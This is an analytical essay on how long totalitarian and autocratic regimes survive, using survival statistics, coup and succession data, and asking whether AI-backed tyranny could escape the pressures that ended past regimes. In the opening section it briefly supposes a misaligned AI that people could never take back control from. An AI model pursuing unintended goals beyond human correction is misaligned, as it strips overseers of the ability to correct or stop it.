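# How long totalitarian regimes last, and whether AI removes the weaknesses that ended them

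## What a totalitarian regime is and what ended the known ones

A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to subordinate all of social life to the state through ideology, mass organisation, surveillance and terror. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao are the usual examples. An autocracy, or dictatorship, is any government whose leaders the people cannot choose or remove in free, competitive elections. Most twentieth-century totalitarian regimes have fallen, and some softened when a dominant leader died.

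Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt that this pattern will hold. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that AI could free a dictator from the pressures that ended earlier regimes, namely foreign competition, resistance at home and the problem of succession. It puts the chance of a totalitarian regime entrenching itself indefinitely below 1%, though it calls its calculation highly simplified. A separate worry is that people might never be able to take back control from a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. An AI-backed tyranny, in which a person or small group relies on AI systems for surveillance, force, administration or production, would still have a human ruler who ages and makes enemies, as Stalin did, but its police and clerks may be machines. Would such a tyranny end, as past ones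 did, or would it be as hard to remove as a misaligned AI?

### Defining autocracy and totalitarian rule

Counting autocracies requires a stricter test than the one above. In *New Data Set*, the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz call a government autocratic if its leader took power by any route other than a reasonably fair, competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population could vote. They also accept indirect election by a mostly elected body, and constitutional succession to an elected leader. A government that wins office fairly becomes autocratic on the day it arrests its opponents. A system also becomes autocratic when the army bans popular parties or dictates important policies to the politicians.

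"Totalitarian" is harder to pin down. Opponents of Italian Fascism invented the word, and the Fascists then took it up themselves. Brooker, in *Non-Democratic Regimes*, quotes Mussolini's summary: "everything in the State, nothing outside of the State, nothing against the State". In the 1950s Western scholars extended the term to communist states, and the best-known definition dates from then. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features, all of which a regime had to show at once:

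1. an official ideology that covers every important side of life, promises a perfect final state of mankind and demands at least passive acceptance from everyone;
2. a single mass party under one dictator, with up to a tenth of the population as members and a core of devoted believers;
3. terror, physical or psychological, which the party and secret police direct at real enemies and at arbitrarily chosen groups;
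4. a near-total monopoly of the press, radio and film;
5. a near-total monopoly of weapons;
6. central direction of the whole economy.

Two of these, the monopolies of media and weapons, depended on modern technology. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1969), in *The General Characteristics of Totalitarian Dictatorship*, described totalitarian dictatorship as an adaptation of autocracy to industrial society. They thought it impossible before the twentieth century. If one set of inventions made this kind of rule possible, another set might change it.

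Bäcker and Rak (2021), in *Challenging the theoretical framework of the totalitarian syndrome*, object that the list gives no threshold at which a feature counts as present, so a researcher can label almost any harsh regime totalitarian. They also cite older objections. The historian Carl Schorske pointed out that Friedrich and Brzezinski classed Italy as totalitarian even though the Italian army kept its autonomy from the Fascist party. Leonard Schapiro, a historian of Russia, added that every government wants control of the weapons. These objections weaken the list as a yes-or-no test much more than as a description of an extreme that real governments approach to different degrees, which is roughly how Schorske wanted to use the concept.

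Juan Linz's classification of regimes is better suited to studying how they change. In 1964, writing about Franco's Spain, he argued that many dictatorships were stable without being totalitarian, and he called these authoritarian. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, Linz and Stepan later added a post-totalitarian type for countries that had been totalitarian and kept many of the same institutions. They compare the types on four dimensions.

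| | Totalitarian | Post-totalitarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism | Almost none; the party has destroyed earlier independent groups | Some social and economic life outside party control, but no legitimate political rival | Limited in politics, often wide in society and the economy |
| Ideology | Elaborate, utopian, a real guide to action | Still official, but belief has faded | No guiding ideology, only a general outlook |
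| Mobilisation | Intense, through compulsory organisations | Routine membership, much boredom | Low, apart from brief periods |
| Leadership | No defined limits; unpredictable, often charismatic | Party bodies check the leader; bureaucrats rise | Limits vague on paper, fairly predictable in practice |

They also describe a sultanistic type, in which the ruler treats the state as personal property, follows no real ideology and tends to hand power to relatives. Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu and North Korea under Kim Il Sung leaned strongly this way, although both had communist parties and an official doctrine. Real regimes mix the types, and an AI-backed tyranny might too. A ruler with automated police would have less need of a mass party or of anyone's enthusiasm, so the regime could look more like a sultanistic one with excellent surveillance than like Stalin's.

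### Three hard cases

The term "totalitarian" originated in Fascist Italy, which arguably never became totalitarian itself. In *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, Linz recalls calling it "arrested totalitarianism" because the monarchy, the army and the Church all limited what Mussolini could do. The historian Renzo De Felice likewise judged it imperfectly totalitarian, since it had no mass terror or system of concentration camps and never raised the party above the state. Another historian, Emilio Gentile, replies that the regime did attempt total control, even though it failed, and that its totalitarian side grew in its second decade. Linz concedes that newer Italian research might persuade someone of this. Whichever label is right, the limits on Mussolini mattered, because the king was able to dismiss him in 1943 and have him arrested.

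The Soviet Union after 1953 is a different case, because the same party stayed in power while the system changed. Of the nine members of Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five had disappeared or been shot by 1937. People who survive such a leader have a strong personal reason to limit the power of the next one, and Linz and Stepan expect pressure towards post-totalitarian rule when a dictator dies. Post-totalitarian rule was less bloody, though not always less intrusive. They note that the East German secret police, the Stasi, became more pervasive than its Stalinist predecessors. Conviction faded, especially among middle-ranking officials. Linz and Stepan argue that post-totalitarian regimes that stop evolving are more likely to collapse than totalitarian or authoritarian ones.

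Scholars disagree on how to classify China's system today. *The Totalitarian Gene* (Pei, 2026) reviews a book by the economist Chenggang Xu, who calls the system after Mao "regionally administered totalitarianism". In Xu's account, the Communist Party kept control of appointments, courts, police and property but delegated economic management to the provinces. Pei agrees that the system remained totalitarian at its core. His own recent book goes further and argues that Xi Jinping has taken China back into totalitarianism, according to the podcast Democracy Paradox, which describes the claim as controversial.

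The Council on Foreign Relations' *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China* gives reasons for doubt. The government dropped its zero-Covid policy after the largest protests in decades, and a chat group of nearly 500 mostly liberal scholars, journalists and entrepreneurs has come back under a new name after each of sixteen bans. These examples are anecdotal, but they support the reasonable claim that the state's reach varies by year and by subject. The article adopts the political scientist Tang Tsou's proposal to separate the type of regime from the depth of its reach into society. On that reading, China has had one regime since 1949, whose reach shrank after Mao and has grown again under Xi.

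### Leaders, regimes and spells

How long a dictatorship lasted depends on what one counts. Leader tenure is one person's time in power. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group holds power and who influences it, so one regime can include several leaders. An autocratic spell is an unbroken run of years without democracy and can include several regimes.

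Iran has had one spell since 1925, now 101 years long, which Geddes and colleagues divide into two regimes. The Pahlavi monarchy lasted 54 years under a father and then his son, until the revolution of 1979. The clerical regime that replaced it is 47 years old and has had three supreme leaders. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* that Israeli and US airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 and that his son Mojtaba succeeded him a week later. Mojtaba stayed out of sight, and by July a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). Mojtaba still held the title in early December. Even *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei’s Religious Credentials* (Oghbai, 2026), written for an exiled opposition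 group, treats him as supreme leader.

So a leader's violent death ended a tenure of more than 36 years, but as far as anyone can tell, the regime survived. However, the coding rules would date a new regime from 2026 if officers have quietly displaced clerics as the people who choose leaders, and it is not yet clear from the reports whether they have.

Confusing these measures leads to mistakes. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime understates the durability of autocracies by about half, while counting only transitions to democracy overstates their survival by 100%. They cite a respected book by Adam Przeworski and co-authors, which used data on spells to conclude that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. The data could show only that crises do not make democracy more likely, and a crisis may well replace one dictatorship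 with another. Similarly, AI that keeps one ruler in office for life would not necessarily make the regime permanent.

### The known cases

The table gives the life of each regime, except for China, where it gives only the Maoist period. Lengths are to the nearest year.

| Regime | Years | Length | Immediate cause of the end or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 | Conquest by the Allied armies |
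| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 | 21 | Allied landing in Sicily; Fascist leaders voted against Mussolini and the king dismissed him |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 | Terror eased after Stalin's death in 1953; the state broke up after Gorbachev's reforms |
| Maoist China | 1949–1976 | 27 | Mao's death; the Communist Party still rules |
| Albania | 1944–1992 | 47 | Protests forced the party to allow rivals, and it lost the 1992 election |
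| Romania | 1947–1989 | 42 | Popular uprising; the army stopped shooting at the crowds |
| Khmer Rouge (Cambodia) | 1975–1979 | 4 | Vietnamese invasion |
| North Korea | 1948– | 78 so far | None; power has twice passed from father to son |

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime, and the threat of invasion led Mussolini's colleagues to turn against him. The deaths of Stalin and Mao ended the worst of the terror, but the Soviet regime lasted another 38 years and the Chinese one has lasted another 50. The short lifespans of past regimes offer limited reassurance, because totalitarian rule is only about a century old, so no example could have lasted 200 years, and North Korea's regime has not ended.

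Eight cases is a very small sample, and the cases are not independent. The Second World War accounts for two of the endings and the collapse of European communism for three more. The list is also open to dispute. The historian François Furet, whom Linz quotes, applied the term "totalitarian" only to Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia. Linz and Stepan tried a mechanical count and found nine countries, out of 125 that were not established democracies, that received the worst possible score for political rights and civil liberties every year from 1978 to 1987. This count measures repression but captures little of ideology or mobilisation.

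Conclusions about how totalitarian regimes end can depend on which regimes are counted as totalitarian. Pei reports Xu's view that only revolution has ever replaced totalitarian rule, as in Eastern Europe in 1989. But Hungary's communists were already accepting the legitimacy of other parties before they lost power. Late communist Hungary is therefore a counterexample to Xu's view if it counts as totalitarian. Linz and Stepan classify it as post-totalitarian, which would mean it shows only that a regime that has already softened can end through its own reforms.

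For these reasons, much of the argument must rely on the wider record of dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, enough to compare the different ways regimes end. But most of those regimes never attempted total control. A military junta that fell after five years is weak evidence about how long a police state like Stalin's could last. It is better evidence about rulers' dependence on other people, which both kinds of regime share.

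### The people a ruler depends on

No dictator can govern alone. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* describes how Hafez al-Assad of Syria, late in his life, had to assemble a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and party officials before his son could inherit the presidency. Such insiders are the ruling elite, who share power with the ruler and whose joint support keeps the regime in place. They can also remove the ruler by force, which is called a coup here whether or not they are soldiers. Svolik finds that coups account for about two-thirds of the cases in which dictators lost office unconstitutionally.

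The enforcers rank below the elite. They are the soldiers, police, informers, censors and officials who carry out the regime's orders. They rarely choose the ruler, but they can refuse to shoot or ignore disobedience. The population is everyone else. They can revolt, and even when they don't, the regime depends on their work and has to guess their real opinions. Svolik describes two basic conflicts in a dictatorship, between the rulers and the ruled and among those who share power. In both, no independent authority can enforce agreements, and violence is every side's last resort.

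The groups overlap, since a general who runs the secret police belongs to the elite and commands enforcers. The distinction still matters for AI, because a system that can replace a policeman may not be able to replace a minister, and a regime that uses AI to read private messages still needs people to grow food. Two of the causes in the table, the ruler's death and foreign invasion, can end a regime even if everyone in these groups stays loyal.

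## How long dictatorships last, counted as a yearly risk of collapse

Researchers usually measure how well dictatorships survive by the hazard rate, the chance that a regime still in power will end in the coming year. For autocracies since 1946, it has averaged about 5%. That figure follows from Geddes and colleagues' data on 280 regimes, which ruled for a combined 4,587 years. In 2010, 54 of the regimes were still in power, so about 226 had ended, or 4.9% per year of rule.

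A risk of 5% sounds small, but it compounds. Out of 100 regimes, 95 survive the first year, about 90 the second and about 60 the tenth. If the risk never changes, the share still in power after *t* years is close to

S(t) = exp(−ht)

where *h* is the hazard rate and exp(−ht) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ht. The expected life is 1/h, which is 20 years at 5%. Half the regimes have gone after about 0.69/h years, or 14 years, and 14 years is also the median that Geddes and colleagues report. Fewer than 1% reach a century.

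A regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. To give an average dictatorship that chance, AI would have to cut its yearly risk about seventyfold and keep it that low. Regimes that start out sturdier than average would need a smaller reduction.

### Which regimes last longest

Geddes and colleagues sort autocracies by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. A ruling party controls them in a party-led regime, a royal family in a monarchy, and a group of officers who can restrain one another in a military regime. In a personalist regime, control belongs to one ruler whom neither party nor army can restrain. About 13% of military regimes fail each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, although the data contain only 19 monarchies. The median military or personalist regime lasts eight years, and party-led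 regimes last considerably longer.

*Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that concentrating power in one person lengthens the life of regimes led by soldiers but shortens the life of those led by parties. If AI let a ruler govern without consulting the party, it might therefore make a party-state more fragile, at least until AI could do what the party had done.

Regimes born of social revolution are the most durable group on record. Levitsky and Way (2022) define a social revolution as the violent overthrow of a regime from below, with mass mobilisation and the collapse of the old state, followed by a rapid remaking of society. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* they count twenty such regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900. Of these twenty, 71% lasted at least thirty years, against 19% of the rest. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, those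 percentages correspond to yearly risks of about 1.1% and 5.5%, which fits their estimate that revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the usual rate.

Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries' radical measures make enemies and provoke civil or foreign war, which destroys some new regimes outright. Revolutionary governments in Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919 lasted only months. Regimes that survive tend to have a united elite, a strong and loyal security apparatus, and no rival organisations left in society. Twenty cases is a small sample, and something else might cause both revolution and durability. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions usually happen where the state is weak or has lost a war, which should make the next regime less durable. The gap in durability also remains when they control for income, growth, oil and type of regime.

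Press summaries can make the gap between revolutionary and other autocracies look smaller than it is. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives average lifespans of nearly 40 years for revolutionary autocracies and 15 for others, from *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). Nine of the twenty revolutionary regimes were still in power when Levitsky and Way drew up their list, so an average like this counts only the years those nine had lasted by then.

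Totalitarian regimes only partly overlap with this group. It includes the Soviet Union, China, Albania and the Khmer Rouge, but not Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Romania or North Korea. Six of these eight regimes ended in about 355 years of combined rule, a rate of 1.7% a year, counting Communist Party rule in China as one regime up to 2026. With so few endings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.7%. Scholars may also be more willing to call a regime totalitarian if it lasted long enough to remake society, which would make the estimate too low.

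The table applies the formula to these estimates, treating each risk as constant.

| Regimes | Yearly risk | Expected life | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 13% | 8 years | 1 in 440,000 | Effectively none |
| All autocracies, 1946–2010 | 5% | 20 years | 0.7% | Effectively none |
| Monarchies | 2% | 50 years | 14% | 1 in 490 million |
| Eight totalitarian cases | 1.7% | 59 years | 18% | About 1 in 20 million |
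| Born of social revolution | 1.1% | 88 years | 32% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Needed for even odds of 1,000 years | 0.07% | 1,440 years | 93% | 50% |

### Calm and stormy periods

The risk also varies by period. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates the beginnings and ends of more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, in 197 countries and colonies from 1789 to 2016. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1% to 5% of regimes broke down in a typical year. About 20% broke down in 1848, when there were revolutions across Europe, and the share was nearly as high in the years just after each world war.

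The study's statistical model, which looks for abrupt shifts in how often regimes break down, identified two turbulent periods, 1798–1881 and 1913–1995, each followed by a calmer one. Most of the years that Geddes and colleagues cover fall in the second turbulent period, so a yearly risk of 5% may be too high for an ordinary dictatorship today. Breakdown was also more likely in poor countries, after weak growth, and in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. The harshest autocracies break down less often than the half-open ones, which fits the low rate for the totalitarian cases.

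Any estimate of the yearly risk of collapse depends on what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes than Geddes and colleagues do. Their data set has 925 regimes, compared with 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes in the older one. They split the Iranian monarchy of 1925–1979 into three regimes, at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, because the rules for choosing who governed changed each time. Such splits shorten the average regime and raise the estimated yearly risk. But the choice of data set hardly affects which conditions predict breakdown, so comparisons between kinds of regime are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

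### Leaders fall more often than regimes

The two-thirds share of coups among unconstitutional exits comes from Svolik's count of 316 leaders who lost office that way between 1946 and 2008. For 303 of them the manner of exit is clear:

- regime insiders removed 205;
- popular uprisings removed 32;
- 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise;
- assassins killed 20;
- foreign intervention removed 16.

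The count excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Insiders still account for most of the removals when Svolik leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year.

These shares count the removal of leaders, while the 5% hazard counts the collapse of regimes, so they don't show that coups cause two-thirds of regime collapses. One of Svolik's 205 is Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev in 1964, and the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. Leaders lasted about seven years on average. An officer from the dictator's inner circle who replaces him keeps the system, while an invading army or a revolution is more likely to remove both the leader and the system.

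Ancient Rome is an extreme case of a regime outlasting its rulers. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* counts 43 violent deaths among 69 emperors, yet the western empire lasted until 476.

Dictatorship often continues after a regime ends. More than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues record brought in a new autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Democracy followed fewer than one in five endings by coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion, but nearly three-quarters of those that came through elections or rule changes by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that other conditions in the country may explain both how a regime ended and what came next. By one common measure, the median unbroken spell of autocracy lasts 28 years, twice as long as the median regime.

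Coups have also become a less common way for dictators to lose power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, report that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the decade to 2012. The share who left amid revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, around the Arab Spring. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite the decline of military regimes, Western governments' suspension of aid after coups, and social media, which make protest easier to organise. They add that social media also help dictators track opponents.

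Their percentages are not comparable with Svolik's, because they include leaders who died in office or left by constitutional means. A rise in revolts' share of exits can also overstate any rise in the number of revolts, because shares must add up to 100%. If coups fell from 50% of exits to 10% and nothing else changed, the share of revolts would rise from 4% to about 7% without any additional revolts. The rest of the increase suggests that revolts became more common relative to other exits. But soldiers have since removed the rulers of Zimbabwe in 2017, Sudan in 2019 and Gabon in 2023, so it would be premature to conclude that coups have ended.

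### Removing one cause leaves the others

Any of several causes can end a regime, and it ends when the first of them occurs. Statisticians call these competing risks. If the causes act independently, their yearly rates add up to the total hazard, which is the regime's overall yearly rate of collapse. Removing one cause then lowers the total by that cause's rate.

Suppose, generously, that AI removed two-thirds of a 5% yearly risk of collapse. The remaining risk would be 1.67% a year, which would raise a regime's expected life from 20 years to 60, and about one regime in five would reach a century. Suppose instead that the only remaining danger was foreign conquest, at 0.5% a year. Expected life would then be 200 years, but the chance of reaching 1,000 would still be less than 1%. For about an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to fall to 0.07%. AI would have to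 eliminate nearly 99% of the risk to achieve that for an average dictatorship, and about 94% for a revolutionary regime.

A dictator's allies are the largest single threat to him, and Svolik calls dictators "established" once their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Established dictators tend to rule for a long time, but their rule ends in other ways. An uprising ended Muammar Gaddafi's rule in Libya, a foreign occupation ended Saddam Hussein's in Iraq, and Stalin died of a stroke.

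The causes are not independent, so subtracting shares can mislead in either direction. A single shock often sets off several of them. Djuve and colleagues find that weak economic growth predicts both coups and uprisings, so an AI system that kept the economy growing might lower both risks. One cause can also lead to another. Their data set can record more than one process for the same breakdown, for instance when a mass revolt prompts the army to step in. In Romania in 1989, crowds took to the streets and soldiers then refused to keep shooting. Had the state kept people off the streets, the army would have had no order to refuse. Preventing an early cause can therefore prevent collapses that a table would list under a later one.

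Protecting a ruler from one threat can also make another worse. Stalin's purges left nobody able to overrule him, and in 1941 he ignored repeated intelligence reports of a coming German invasion. He had also ordered existing fortifications dismantled, which left the army with little protection in the rear. Levitsky and Way describe the Soviet regime as close to collapse in the weeks after the invasion. A coup-proof ruler with AI might likewise make a catastrophic mistake that nobody could stop, unless the AI improved the ruler's judgement and the ruler listened to it.

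### Whether regimes weaken with age

The arithmetic so far assumes that a regime's yearly risk of collapse doesn't change with age. This is convenient but probably false. Djuve and colleagues note that regimes are typically most fragile when young. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political systems last, finds that the risk is U-shaped in many countries. It starts high, falls and stays flat for a time, then rises again as the system loses legitimacy.

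The best-known evidence on how a state's age affects its risk of collapse concerns premodern states. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) uses methods that medical researchers use to study deaths. One of its two databases covers 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the other covers 291 polities, according to a summary on the website Resilience. The risk of a state's ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, according to an account from Washington State University, so hardly anyone lives far past 100, whereas a few states lasted for a very long time.

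Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the rise, such as environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates farming states and produces a similar timescale from one mechanism, in which population growth leaves more people wanting elite positions than there are positions to fill. In the simulation, states that form after an earlier collapse last only about 200 years before they collapse too.

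Not all the evidence points to ageing. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about how long extraterrestrial civilisations might remain detectable, found that a constant yearly risk of collapse, with a mean lifespan of 336 years, fits past human civilisations well, though it acknowledges that its sample is neither representative nor unbiased. The work on premodern states deserves more weight because it was designed to test for ageing and used far more careful data. But it covers states, which can outlive their regimes, as Romania's outlived Ceaușescu's. The risk also levelled off at an age of 200, which no modern party-led, military or personalist regime has come near. Scheffer, in a statement from the University of Exeter, accepts that modern societies differ from the ones he studied but does not expect them to be immune to the same pressures.

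Levitsky and Way offer more direct evidence of what happens over decades. They find that the strengths of revolutionary regimes wear out at different speeds. Unity among the leaders goes first, as the founders die and their successors stay more for careers and patronage than for belief. The willingness to shoot into crowds also fades. Soviet use of heavy force against protesters fell sharply in the mid-1960s, once the founding generation had gone, and in the late 1980s the leadership struggled to get the armed forces to act. Surveillance and party control of the army last much longer, and in China surveillance has even improved with age. AI would therefore most obviously strengthen surveillance, which was already slow to decay. It is harder to say whether AI could also replace the founders' unity or their readiness to kill.

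### Why averages say little about the rare regime that lasts

Among surviving dictatorships, the yearly risk of collapse can fall after the early years even if no regime becomes sturdier. Fragile regimes tend to collapse sooner, so sturdy ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 10,000 dictatorships, of which 98% face a constant 5% risk of collapse each year and the other 2% face only 0.1%. The number of surviving regimes would change as follows.

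| Age in years | Regimes left | Durable regimes among them | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 995 | 19% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 247 | 73% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 164 | Over 99% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 74 | Practically all | 0.1% |

At the start, this population looks almost the same as one in which every regime faces a 5% yearly risk of collapse, with a median life of 14.3 years instead of 13.9. But 74 of its 10,000 regimes reach 1,000 years. If they all faced a 5% risk, realistically none would be expected to last that long. The average risk mostly reflects regimes that will soon be gone, while the chance of a regime lasting 1,000 years depends almost entirely on the 2% of regimes with the lowest risk.

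Such a minority would be easy to miss in real data. Two per cent of the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied would be about six, and over 65 years six durable regimes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones that survived by luck. This weakens any argument that AI-backed tyranny cannot last because dictatorships typically fall within a generation. It does not support the opposite conclusion, because nobody has shown that a dictatorship with a yearly risk of 0.1% has ever existed. In the invented population, a regime that had lasted 78 years, as North Korea's has, would have a 48% chance of being one of the durable kind. If durable regimes made up 0.2% of the population instead of 2%, the chance would be about 8%, and the record since 1946 is too short to distinguish between those two shares.

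## The ruler's death and the choice of a successor

A regime has to deal with both the dictator's death and the choice of a successor. Medicine might one day prevent the death. Succession is a political problem, and some regimes have learned to manage it quite well.

Natural death matters most for rulers who have survived the other threats to their power. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how autocrats other than monarchs left office between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31% died in office, 24% fell to revolts and 10% to coups. Among personalist rulers who had been in power that long and were at least 65, half died in office. Coups, the main threat to most dictators, become rarer the longer a ruler stays in power.

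### The crown prince problem

A ruler who names an heir risks creating a rival, because officials who expect the heir to take over begin to court him, and their support could help him take power early. If the ruler names nobody, he avoids that danger but makes a struggle more likely when he dies. Political scientists call this dilemma the crown prince problem.

Most autocrats put off choosing a successor, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give examples of what can happen to those who don't. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019, after 29 years in power, but kept directing affairs as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. Choosing an heir can also turn the elite against the ruler. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass Egypt to his son Gamal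 caused the unrest among insiders that opened the way for the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017 when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

A strong ruling party makes succession easier because it gives insiders a place to bargain and a reason to agree quickly. Their careers depend on the party, and an open fight might destroy it. Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, a reprinted article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, credits ruling parties with keeping the regimes in power when dominant leaders died in Syria in 2000 and Ethiopia in 2012.

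Fixed rules can also help a regime survive its ruler's death, provided somebody has the power to enforce them. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania's constitution came to include term limits and made the vice-president the successor if the president died. Presidents also kept the same vice-president for long periods. Guinea's constitution set out no clear succession, and its president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, changed his defence ministers often and had none for much of his rule. When Touré died in 1984, the army seized power, dissolved the party and abolished the constitution. When Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, died in 2021, his vice-president took over as the constitution required, and the ruling party is still in office.

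Meng argues that succession rules hold only when they shift real power. A vice-president who stays in office for years builds a following, and other insiders can unite behind him if the ruler breaks his promises. A ruler who accepts an effective succession rule therefore still faces the crown prince problem. He takes on a permanent rival, and in return the regime has a better chance of outliving him. A rule that exists only on paper may have little effect on the ruler's security or the regime's survival. After President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution called for the chairman of the Senate to take over, but the elite chose the prime minister and the regime carried on.

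Hereditary succession gives insiders an obvious candidate without a contest. A son also has less reason than a general to try to seize power early, since he can expect to inherit if he waits, and his claim rests on his father's standing. Sons succeeded their fathers in Syria in 2000, Azerbaijan in 2003 and Togo in 2005. But heredity limits the choice to a few people, who may be incompetent or too young, and it gives brothers and uncles a claim too.

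### What followed 79 natural deaths

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) studies all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares these deaths with all other ways autocrats lost power.

| | Natural death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
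| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Democracy followed, where the regime ended | 30% | 46% |

The reprinted article gives a higher survival figure, 92%. It also counts 79 deaths, though for 1946–2014. Of 79 cases, 92% is about 73 survivals and 87% is about 69, a difference of four regimes. The article, which appeared before the journal version, doesn't specify how long a regime had to last to count as surviving. It may therefore include a few that got through the handover but fell within the next year, or some cases may have been reclassified between the two versions. The 87% figure is better because it has a definite time limit.

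Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the high survival rate to the insiders who remain when a ruler dies. A coup or an uprising shows that powerful people wanted change. When a ruler dies naturally in office, the insiders around him had chosen to keep him, and they have good reason to find a replacement who will protect their positions. They may also block a successor who wants change. After taking power in Syria, Bashar al-Assad released political prisoners and loosened controls on the press, until his father's old associates blocked him.

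Regimes with weak institutions are more likely to collapse when their leader dies. About 22% of highly personalised dictatorships did so, compared with 6% of those with a strong party, military or royal family. An expert interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) similarly puts the survival rate of personalist regimes at about 80%. Recent coups or protests add to the risk.

Comparing 87% with 43% can easily mislead, though. Many of the "other exits" were attempts to bring down the regime, so we should expect fewer regimes to have survived them. The rulers who died in office had also governed for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the rest, so their regimes were probably sturdier to begin with. To measure the effect of a ruler's death, we would need to know how the same regimes would have fared if the ruler had lived.

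Within a year of the ruler's natural death, 13% of regimes had fallen. By a rough estimate from the five-year figures, about 3% of the regimes that survived that year fell in each of the next four, so the first-year rate was about four times as high. A ruler's natural death seems to destabilize a regime only briefly, and most regimes survive it.

### Assassinations and chance

To measure the effect of a leader's death more cleanly, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on serious attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875. *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they found 298, counting only those in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb. Of these, 59 killed the leader.

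Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. Comparing countries with and without attempts would reveal little, because those countries differ in other ways. Once the weapon has gone off, the result depends mostly on luck, such as the path of a bullet or a small change in the leader's schedule. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken checked that success was largely unrelated to prior conditions in the country. If that is right, the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the murdered leaders had lived.

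A country whose autocrat died in an assassination attempt was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. Its later changes of leader were 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures. Differences were still visible a decade or more later. The killing of democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Part of the gap may come from the failed attempts, since a ruler who survives one can use it as an excuse for a crackdown, but Jones and Olken's further analysis suggests that the successful attempts account for much more of it.

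This result is compatible with the evidence from the 79 natural deaths. A rise of 13 points still leaves most autocracies undemocratic a year later, and most regimes can survive a ruler's death even if it makes change more likely. The two studies also cover different kinds of death. An assassin can kill a new or unpopular ruler, and does so without warning, whereas rulers who die naturally in office tend to have kept their allies for a long time, and those allies often have months to prepare. The outcomes differ too, because a regime can end without a move towards democracy or survive one.

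### How illness weakens loyalty

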